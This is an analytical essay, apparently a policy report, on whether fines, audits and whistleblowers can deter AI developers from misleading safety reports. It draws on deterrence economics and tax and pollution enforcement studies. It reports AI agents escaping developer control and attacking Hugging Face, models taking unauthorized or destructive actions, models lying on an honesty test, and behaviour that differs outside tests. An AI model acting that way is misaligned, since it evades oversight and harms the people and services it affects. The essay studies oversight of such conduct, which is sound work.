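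State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. Singer and colleagues likewise conclude that California has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A broader definition would bring in more reports, including many about minor events. But a missed warning probably does more harm than an unnecessary form, particularly while there are so few developers.

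California instead opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 16 November, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

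If the court agrees, developers will have to take into account older laws whose penalties do not depend on SB 53's definitions. That would strengthen deterrence, but it could also lead developers' lawyers to advise publishing fewer assurances, since each one might become evidence.

### The missing risk tiers

A second dispute concerns what OpenAI published about models it did release. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published a safety framework to comply with the law. The framework names four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and describes risk tiers from 1 to 3. OpenAI did not assign any tiers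 in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. In its cards, it assesses models under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It gave Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk, so it did disclose at least one unfavourable result. But according to the Midas Project, the framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just highlighted.

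OpenAI's May document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves the company some discretion. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches, but it does not explicitly promise to publish the tiers. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and sets out no tiers for manipulation.

The Midas Project might have a better argument in the statute itself, which requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk with each new model. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did this for Astra, the law required a summary, and if it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework. The company could answer that Astra's system card contains such a summary under another name.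 There, OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than an earlier model to take unauthorized or destructive actions in realistic tests. A court or the attorney general would have to decide whether this amounts to an assessment of catastrophic risk. The attorney general's office said in September that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, but the suit it filed in November concerns cybersecurity incidents.

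OpenAI and the Midas Project had already had a similar argument in February over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities as high, and the Midas Project said that rating should have triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026).

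Both disputes are about what the company promised, and neither involves a test score that anyone has shown to be false. We would expect this from the evidence on norms. It is only weak support, though, because outsiders can compare a card with a published framework but cannot discover a false score.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. One objection is that this rewards companies for promising little. Forlini quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, as saying that developers can write their own rules and only have to keep to them. A vague promise is then safer for a developer than a precise limit, because it is almost impossible to break.

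Gallagher makes the Midas Project's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, using Anthropic as the main example. Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy that committed it to pause development if it could not meet certain safety conditions. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy the law. That framework defines risk tiers but, in Gallagher's reading, ties no binding safeguards to them. The detailed policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's central commitment to pause.

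The timing suggests that Anthropic's lawyers did not want detailed promises to become enforceable, but the company might have dropped the commitment even without the law. OpenAI also keeps two frameworks, and the one it wrote for regulators includes a danger that the older one reportedly leaves out. Legal duties can therefore lead a company to promise more, even if they also make it word its promises cautiously.

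The policy analyst Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has defended the law's flexibility. Gallagher reports the argument that AI is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards, and that people who understand the technology should lead. Ball has a point about technical detail, because a statute that named particular weapons tests in 2025 might already require obsolete ones.

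Even rules that developers write for themselves can inform outsiders if they are precise. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. Outsiders could question these releases only because the framework included a number. One result just under a limit does not prove manipulation, but the Gujarat pollution readings are a reason to examine it more closely.

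Unravelling should protect strong frameworks if readers take a vague one as a sign that the developer has something to hide, but the experiment by Jin and colleagues is a reason to doubt that most readers will. Still, developers have to publish and justify material changes, so specialists can at least see when a developer drops a promise.

Audits could make the problem worse. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with its thin framework, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Once the Illinois audits begin, each precise promise will also give the auditor something to find fault with. If the objection is right, developers will replace numerical limits with phrases about judgement before January 2028. Anyone can test this prediction by comparing successive versions of the published frameworks.

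One remedy is to have someone other than the companies or legislators write the minimum standards. American accounting rules come from an expert non-profit board supervised by a federal regulator, and Gallagher suggests a comparable arrangement for AI. Borrowing from Kaplow and Shavell, a state could also set a modest minimum with full penalties, and fine a developer much less if it promptly reports breaking a stricter promise of its own. Developers would then risk smaller fines when they make ambitious promises, but would still face the full fine for hiding a broken one.

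## Are the fines large enough to deter AI developers?

A developer that leaves a failed weapons test out of its system card may avoid delaying its launch. According to deterrence theory, a fine prevents this only if the developer expects to lose more than it gains from the omission. Developers don't publish what a delay would cost them, so the comparison of fines and gains below is rough and uses illustrative amounts.

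### The break-even point

Let G be the gain from a misleading report, F the fine and p the detection probability. The result depends on what happens to the gain when someone finds out:

- If the developer keeps the gain, it earns G − pF on average. The misleading report then loses money only if p is above G/F.
- If the developer has to give up the gain, it earns (1 − p)G − pF on average. The misleading report then loses money if p is above G/(G + F).

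Taking back what a developer gained by cheating, without also fining it, deters nobody unless detection is certain, because a developer that is caught ends up no worse off than an honest one.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and a misleading card is worth one week of it, about $960 million. That is probably too high for a short delay, because older models would keep selling, some customers would buy later, and revenue is not profit. The table therefore also uses a tenth of that amount. For each amount, it gives the detection probability above which honesty is more profitable.

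| Penalty | $960 million gain, kept | $960 million gain, given up | $96 million gain, kept | $96 million gain, given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum per violation) | Cannot deter | 99.9% | Cannot deter | 99.0% |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | Cannot deter | 99.7% | Cannot deter | 97.0% |
| $1.5 billion (European maximum, 3% of turnover) | 64% | 39% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
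| $3 billion (twice the European maximum) | 32% | 24% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| $1.5 billion and a 13-week withdrawal of the model | 15% | 13% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

This developer earns $1 million about every ten minutes, so the American fines hardly affect the calculation. Fines for several violations can add up, and Fortune reported in February that penalties under California's law could reach millions of dollars. But a court would have to find 96 violations and impose the maximum fine for each before the total matched the smaller gain.

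A European fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly turnover, or about 11 days of revenue, so it can exceed any gain worth less than that. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a fine based on its total turnover would be larger relative to its gain from one AI model than the same percentage would be for a company that sells only AI.

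The European fine's deterrent effect also depends on how often the AI Office would detect a misleading report. If the office closely examined half of all reports and found the fault in half of the misleading ones it examined, the detection probability would be 25%. That is enough to deter a developer that stands to make the smaller gain, but not one that stands to make the larger gain. Even 25% may be optimistic, because the office has few enforcement staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that 34 people work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission could also impose less than the maximum fine. If it imposed $150 million, deterring a developer from seeking the smaller gain would again require a detection probability of 64%, or 39% if the developer also had to give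 up the gain.

### Taking a model off the market

The last row of the table adds a withdrawal from the market, which the AI Office can request. If the model brings in 40% of the developer's revenue, or $20 billion a year, thirteen weeks off the market would cost the developer $5 billion, more than three times the maximum fine. Adding this withdrawal to a fine of only $1 million would lower the break-even point for the larger gain from 99.9% to 16%, provided the developer also gave up the gain.

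A withdrawal, in which an authority stops sales of a model, is effective because the developer loses more when the model is worth more, which is also when it is more tempted to hide a bad test result. A fixed fine does not rise with the model's value, and a fine based on turnover is only loosely linked to what a particular model earns.

The calculation assumes that the authority would order the withdrawal. It might not, because hospitals, banks and software companies may rely on the model by the time anyone discovers the missing test, and they would bear part of the cost. If the authority would act in only one case out of ten, the threat costs the developer $500 million on average, less than doubling the fine would. In this example, the threat costs the developer more than doubling the fine only if the authority would carry it out in at least 30% of the cases it detects.

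A milder measure might therefore deter more, such as barring a developer from releasing its next model until it has published the missing results. The developer would lose the time it was trying to save, and people already using the current model could keep using it.

### Do companies respond to fines?

Research on corporate crime only weakly supports the formula, which treats a company as a single decision-maker that compares averages. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues' *What Works?* (2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions (such as fines and prosecutions), regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combined measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest inspecting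 companies regularly while cooperating with or educating the industry, but expect a mixture of measures to achieve the most.

The detailed figures in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier review by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), don't justify concluding that fines work only when a regulator combines them with something else. The review expresses many of the effects as correlations, where 0 means no relation between a measure and compliance and 1 means a perfect one.

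| Measure applied to companies | Number of estimates | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Combined measures | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The two estimates, 0.083 and 0.114, are both small and nearly the same, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the data don't show that combined measures deter better than punitive sanctions. Only the combined measures count as statistically significant, but that is because their interval just excludes zero and the one for punitive sanctions just includes it. Nobody has measured either effect well.

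The negative figure for regulatory policy is harder to interpret, because eight other estimates, from direct comparisons between groups of companies, showed a large deterrent effect. Simpson and colleagues conjecture that heavy regulation may provoke defiance. Or regulators may inspect the worst companies most often, in which case inspections would be correlated with violations even if each inspection reduced them. Most of the studies could not rule this out, and Simpson and colleagues rated the overall quality of the evidence as low.

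The weak results for punishment may be consistent with the formula. Simpson and colleagues write that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. Under those conditions, the formula predicts little deterrence.

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), a study of American pulp and paper mills by Shimshack and Ward, comes closer to isolating the effect of a fine. It examines how often mills broke the limits in their water pollution permits before and after the authorities fined a mill in the same state. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on the other mills as on the one that was fined. Warnings and other nonmonetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

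The other mills had paid no fines and the law had not changed, but they had learned that the regulator was willing to fine. Shimshack and Ward call this the regulator's reputation, and in the formula it raises the developer's estimate of p. A study that looked only at whether the fined company improved would miss most of the benefit, which may be another reason why punishment appears to have little effect in some of the research.

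A first fine for a misleading system card would probably attract even more attention than a fine for a paper mill, because the AI industry is so small. In the European Union, it could raise developers' estimates of p from near zero to well above the 6% needed to deter the smaller gain. In California, the fine itself would deter much less, because even a certain fine of $1 million is less than $96 million. The evidence from paper mills also gives reason to doubt that talks with the company, the AI Office's preferred first step, will have much effect on other developers unless a fine sometimes follows.

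### The Harrington paradox

Many companies comply even when the expected fine is lower than the cost of compliance. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who described it in 1988 in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*. American regulators rarely inspected most plants for pollution and seldom fined those they caught breaking the rules, yet the plants appeared to comply most of the time.

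Harrington's own explanation is that regulators put companies with a clean record in one group and known violators in another, which they inspect more often and fine more heavily. A violator can return to the first group if an inspector finds that it is complying. A violation therefore costs a company more than the fine for it, because it also exposes the company to heavier fines later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs a company 10 units a year and the regulator inspects half of the companies in each group every year. A company with a clean record gets only a warning if caught violating, but it moves to the second group. There the fine is 16 units, so a violation costs 8 on average. That is less than the cost of compliance, so a company that looked only one year ahead would never comply.

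A company that thinks further ahead would do better to violate while its record is clean and comply while it is in the second group. It spends an average of two years in each, so complying costs it 10 units a year half the time, or 5 a year overall. If it never complied, it would stay in the second group and pay 8 a year. The regulator gets compliance half the time from a company that would otherwise never comply, without ever fining it.

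Others doubt there is much of a paradox. Nyborg and Telle (2006) found that Norwegian authorities were lenient about plants' minor violations but threatened serious violators with severe penalties. Minor violations were common and serious ones were rare, as ordinary deterrence theory would predict. Reported compliance can also be too high when nobody checks the reports, as in Gujarat. Norms and the fear of bad publicity could explain some of the remaining compliance.

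Harrington's mechanism suits AI developers in one respect, because they publish system cards often enough to care how a regulator will treat the next one. New York and Illinois have a weak version of it. They raise the maximum fine from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, which gives them almost no leverage. The European Union's version could have more effect. Christoph writes that companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI can expect more trust from the Commission, while others can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta had not signed by the end of July. To match Harrington's model, the Commission would also have to withdraw its trust from signatories that mislead it.

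### When a lost reputation costs more than the fine

A developer that is caught may lose customers, staff and investors as well as paying the fine. Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated such losses in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), a study of 585 American companies accused of misreporting their accounts. They took the fall in each company's share price as the news came out, then subtracted the part that corrected a price inflated by the false accounts and the part that reflected expected fines and legal settlements. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that investors expected the company to sell less or pay more for credit.

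For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and about $3 more. Legal penalties made up only 36 cents of the extra loss, while damage to the company's reputation made up $2.71.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that when companies broke environmental laws, their share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. False accounts probably lead to larger losses because they deceive people who do business with the company and can demand better terms or leave. Pollution mostly hurts neighbours, who may never have bought anything from the company. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found the same pattern among British financial firms, whose reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but which had no such losses when it had harmed others.

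A misleading weapons test is closer to pollution, because it endangers the potential victims of an attack rather than the developer's customers. A business that uses the model to write software gets the same product either way. Customers have much more reason to react if a developer misled them about whether its agents delete files or leak data. Concern for their reputation should therefore make developers more honest about faults that affect their users than about catastrophic risks, which are the subject of the new laws. Lying about catastrophic risks could still hurt a developer, since customers may reasonably wonder what else it would lie about, and many AI researchers care about these risks when they choose an employer.

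Even a modest reputational loss would outweigh the American fines. If the chance of detection is 25%, a penalty must exceed four times the gain to deter a developer that keeps the gain even when caught. That threshold is $384 million for the $96 million gain. A $1 million fine covers almost none of it, but losing 0.8% of a year's revenue would be enough. The $960 million gain would require a loss of almost 8%.

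### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under any of the four AI laws. The European Commission has been the most active. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. They also covered cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

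On 11 September, after further incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. The statement makes the threat somewhat more believable, but developers can't judge how often to expect a restriction until the Commission actually imposes one. Mätzler writes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may matter more than the recall threat for hidden test results.

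The Commission's record on other digital laws suggests fines will take time. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, but Christoph points out that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Christoph thinks the investigations alone made platforms take the law more seriously.

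Fining American companies also draws political opposition. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the European Union of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The paper-mill study supports this view. About four of those months have passed.

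In California, the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could cost the company far more than a fine under SB 53. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the suit succeeds, the lower break-even points in the table, which assume the developer has to give up its gain, would apply. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

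The state is also asking for civil penalties. California's unfair competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The penalties were $1,250 per violation, under this law and a related one on false advertising. A penalty of that size would deter a company from seeking the $96 million gain if the probability of detection were at least 32%, or at least 24% if the company also had to give up the gain. The unfair competition law may now be a better guide than the newer SB 53 to what a misleading safety claim could cost a developer.

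Four non-profits used the same law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, not money. An order that stopped a release would have a similar effect to a withdrawal, but the case has barely begun.

The attorney general's complaint also describes difficulty getting information from a developer after an incident. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office. But the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the allegation is true, even an authority that knows what to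 look for and can legally demand it may take months to establish what happened. A missing test result that nobody has reported would be even harder to find.

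## Can an audit detect a misleading safety report?

More inspections do not necessarily uncover more of the violations that matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this in Gujarat with an experiment that ran alongside the one on private auditors but used the state regulator's own staff. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board raised the number of inspections to the prescribed minimum at a group of plants. The researchers picked these plants at random so that the Board could not choose where to send the extra visits. According to J-PAL, teams of an engineer and a scientist made the visits.

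The Board more than doubled its inspections of these plants and was more than twice as likely to cite them for a violation, but they complied only slightly better than the others. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the legal standard.

The Board had already been visiting those plants. When its staff chose which plants to inspect, half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the ones they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra random visits therefore went mostly to plants with smaller violations, which the Board seldom punished. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection in the experimental group cost a plant, on average, about half as much as one in the comparison group.

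Duflo and colleagues built a model of the Board's decisions and used it to simulate both ways of choosing plants. In the simulation, inspections that the Board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure was not measured at real plants, so it depends on the model being right. The researchers also concluded that the Board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

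Illinois will audit every large developer every year, but auditors still have to choose what to examine at each one. Suppose a system card contains 200 factual statements, one of them misleading, and the auditor has time to check 20. Choosing at random gives a 10% chance of checking the misleading one. Starting with the results closest to the developer's limits, on the models worth most to the company, might raise that to 60%. If developers learn how the auditor chooses, they can put misleading statements where the auditor is less likely to look, so it would make sense to pick a few of the 20 at random.

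An auditor that checks the right statement may still fail to report that it is misleading. In the case of the developer that left out one of its three weapons tests, suppose there is a 90% chance that the auditor asks for every version of the test and an 80% chance that the records are complete. If both are true, suppose there is a 70% chance that the auditor considers the omission misleading and, if it does, an 80% chance that it says so in its report, despite wanting to be rehired. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a detection probability of about 40%, even though the audit is certain to take place.

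### Facts that someone else also knows

Tax authorities detect some lies without an audit, because employers and banks also report the taxpayer's figures to them. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much this matters in Denmark, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

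The auditors found almost no evasion in income that a third party had also reported, such as wages. When only the taxpayer reported the income, as with much income from self-employment, people hid roughly 40% of it. Total evasion was still small, because third parties report most Danish income. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to correct.

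The paper finds that taxpayers who comply are mostly unable to cheat, rather than unwilling. This limits how much norms can explain, since a country's high tax compliance may come from having few opportunities to cheat. The finding doesn't contradict the dice experiments, because people still declared more than half of the income that nobody else reported.

People outside the company can also check parts of a system card. An independent evaluator knows the score on any test it ran, and a cloud provider knows roughly how much computing power a customer rented. Hugging Face could describe what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked it. But a developer's own weapons test may leave no evidence outside the company, and a test it decided not to run may leave no evidence at all.

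If the Danish pattern holds, developers will report accurately where an outsider has the same information, and the misleading statements will be about internal tests. Auditors should spend little time confirming what outside evaluators have already published. A state could copy the Danish arrangement by requiring evaluators to send their results directly to an official as well as to the developer. The developer could still argue that a bad result was an outlier, but the official would notice if it left the result out. However, an employer rarely cares what its staff tell the tax authority, whereas an evaluator may hope for more work from the developer.

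### When companies know what will be measured, and when

American air monitoring shows what can happen when people know the date of a check. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar of the days on which monitoring sites must measure particulates. Many sites measure only every sixth day, because daily measurement costs about twice as much. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the five days in between.

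The air around sites that measured pollution every sixth day contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. Nothing natural follows a six-day cycle, and coincidence is unlikely because Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where a site stopped measuring.

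Local governments probably also acted to reduce pollution on monitored days. Counties and factories both face penalties for dirty air, and cities were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on monitored days, which ask residents and businesses to pollute less. Counties with large gaps also tended to have industries that can easily cut production for a day, such as wood products.

Local agencies can also switch a monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs that agencies skipped measurements when they expected bad air. It found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors. An AI developer could similarly cancel a test because early results suggest the model will do badly. Its safety report would then contain no false statement, and an auditor comparing the report with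 the completed tests would find that they matched.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without needing to know when they would happen. In an official test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The company equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected these conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software reduced them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by fitting instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

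The official laboratories had followed the right procedures and recorded the right numbers, so an auditor who read only their records would have found nothing wrong. Volkswagen was exposed when people it had not expected to test its cars measured their emissions in ordinary driving.

An air monitor records nothing on the days it doesn't run, but a yearly auditor of an AI developer can read the records of the whole year. The developer therefore can't hide a bad test just by choosing when to run it. But if the audit ends every March, the developer could release a model in April and sell it for almost a year before any auditor opens the test records. A newer model may have replaced it by then. A short check of a few randomly chosen releases, within weeks of their launch, would remove the benefit of releasing a model right after an audit.

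### After the audit

In laboratory experiments, people report less income immediately after an audit. This is called the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters because they thought no second shell would land in the same place. In 2009 Kastlunger, Kirchler, Mittone and Pitters varied the timing of audits in an experiment to find out why the effect happens. They concluded that it happens more because participants misjudge the odds of another audit than because they want to win back the money they lost to a fine. They also found that people audited early in the experiment were more compliant later than people audited late.

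A participant who relaxes after an audit is making a mistake if audits are random, but not if they happen on a fixed date each year. The laboratory results may therefore understate how much developers would relax after an audit on a fixed schedule. However, a developer's next auditor can still read records of what the company did in the first month after the last audit, whereas a participant who gets through one round of the game never has to account for it again. We should therefore expect any lapse to be mainly in things that leave no record, such as an informal decision not to investigate a strange result.

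Danish taxpayers who had been audited declared more income the following year. They may have expected the authority to watch them more closely from then on. A history-based audit rule, such as the one in Harrington's model, would make that closer scrutiny official policy.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model in a 2006 laboratory experiment. Participants broke the rules more often when compliance was expensive, and less often when good behaviour gave them a better chance of leaving the stricter group. The model predicts both effects, but it also predicts sudden switches from one behaviour to another. The participants changed gradually, which Cason and Gangadharan attribute to errors in the participants' decisions.

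Harrington's scheme, which uses past behaviour to target inspections, is mainly a way to save on inspections. In 2004 Clark, Friesen and Muller compared it with plain random audits and with a scheme designed to need as few inspections as possible. Random audits produced the most compliance, the inspection-saving scheme needed the fewest inspections, and Harrington's came between them on both. A regulator with the resources to check everyone often therefore has less reason to use past behaviour.

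Illinois has already fixed how often it audits, but an auditor could vary how thorough each audit is. After a clean year, it might read the records and rerun one test. After a material deviation, it might rerun ten tests and interview the staff who ran them. Developers would then have a reason to avoid even deviations too small to attract a fine, because the next audit would be more intrusive.

However, a history-based rule depends on the accuracy of earlier audits. If the first auditor misses the omitted weapons test, the developer gets a clean record and a lighter audit the next year, while a rival that admitted its own bad result might get a heavier one. The rule would need to distinguish bad test results from dishonest reports and require closer audits only for developers that misled their readers.

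### Employees who know the truth

The staff who ran the three weapons tests can tell without an audit that one is missing from the report. In finance, people without a formal duty to find fraud expose a large share of it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Among the cases that an outsider or employee exposed, employees accounted for 17% and auditors for 10%. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees accounted for 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

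Health-care companies may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the rewards. Experiments can isolate the effect of rewards. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) created small firms in the laboratory in which a manager could break the law in a way that helped the firm and harmed people outside it. The employees then decided whether to report it. Financial rewards made them substantially more likely to do so, with little sign that the money crowded out their other motives for reporting.

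Butler and colleagues also let outsiders express approval or disapproval of the employee. This increased reporting when the public understood the harm the violation caused, and reduced it when the public did not. An employee who reports a missing weapons test at an AI developer may face a public that does not understand the harm, because few people outside the industry could explain why one test out of three matters.

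The cartel experiment by Bigoni and colleagues also suggests that paying people to report misconduct can deter it. When members who reported their cartel could earn a reward as well as leniency, prices fell to the competitive level. Cartels have trouble keeping prices up when their members can't trust each other. Similarly, a company might not write a misleading card if it expects its staff to report it.

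Protection from retaliation can encourage false reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) compared two legal standards in the laboratory. The looser one protected any employee who claimed to believe that the employer had committed fraud, while the stricter one required supporting facts. The looser standard brought in more true reports but also more false ones, some from unproductive employees who wanted to avoid dismissal. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate any particular report, which weakened deterrence. The stricter standard reduced these problems.

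California's SB 53 comes closer to the looser standard, because an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a violation or a serious danger. False reports are probably less of a problem for AI than in the experiment. An official told that a test is missing can ask for the test records, and only a few companies are large enough for the strictest rules to apply.

Employees who don't work on critical safety risks, such as a product manager who overhears a discussion of the missing test, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Outside contractors who run tests are not employees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of what employees have reported. In the European Union, people who report breaches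 of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

SB 53 does not offer whistleblowers a reward, and a share of its fines would be small. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. The same percentages of a $1 million fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, while a senior AI researcher could lose company stock worth far more. A reward would also have to make up for the risk to the whistleblower's job. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of the cases where a named employee had exposed a fraud, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

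If an audit has a 40% chance of exposing the missing test and there is a separate 20% chance that an employee will reveal it, the overall chance of exposure is 52% (1 − 0.6 × 0.8). Employees can also help the auditor decide where to look, which was the Gujarat Board's main difficulty. If the auditor interviews the testing staff in private and asks each of them whether any result is missing, at least one person would have to lie to hide it.

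### What an AI auditor can check

Some of the claims in a system card are much easier to verify than others.

| What the developer claims | How an auditor can check | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| It ran a weapons test three times, with these scores | Compare the card with test logs and records of computing use | Informal trials that nobody logged |
| It followed its safety framework before release | Read dated decisions and interview staff | A framework that asks for too little |
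| The model scored 45% on a test | Repeat the test on a stored copy of the model | Abilities that a better set-up would bring out |
| Its safeguards block dangerous requests | Try to get around them | Methods that the auditor did not think of |
| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Examine a sample of real use | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that occurs only outside tests |

Records are the easiest to check. Running a large test takes computing time, so an auditor can use the developer's bills or internal usage logs to find a test missing from the test records. If the logs show three long runs in one week and the card describes two, the auditor can ask about the third. The auditor needs access to the original logs, because a summary from the developer could leave out the same run as the card.

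Repeating a test provides stronger evidence, but only if the test is large enough. Suppose the developer's limit is 50% and it reports a score of 45% on 200 questions. The auditor uses 200 new questions of the same difficulty, and the model scores 52%. If the model's ability were the same both times, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in six, so the auditor could not accuse the developer of misreporting. With 2,000 questions per test, the same gap would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000. The developer also has to keep an exact copy of the model it tested, since later training can change the score.

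A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is harder to verify than a high one. A model that solves a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or too few tools. A developer that would rather not find a problem can test its model this way without falsifying anything. The auditor can repeat the test with a better set-up, but that requires much more skill than reading records.

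*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify their releases partly by pointing to upper bounds on a model's risk, and that hardly any existing tests can still provide such a bound. A test shows that a model's ability is limited only if the model fails part of it. Once models pass every available test for a danger, neither an honest developer trying to prove that a model is safe nor an auditor trying to prove the developer wrong can do so with those tests. Both must then rely on expert judgement, where a misleading statement is hardest to tell from an optimistic one.

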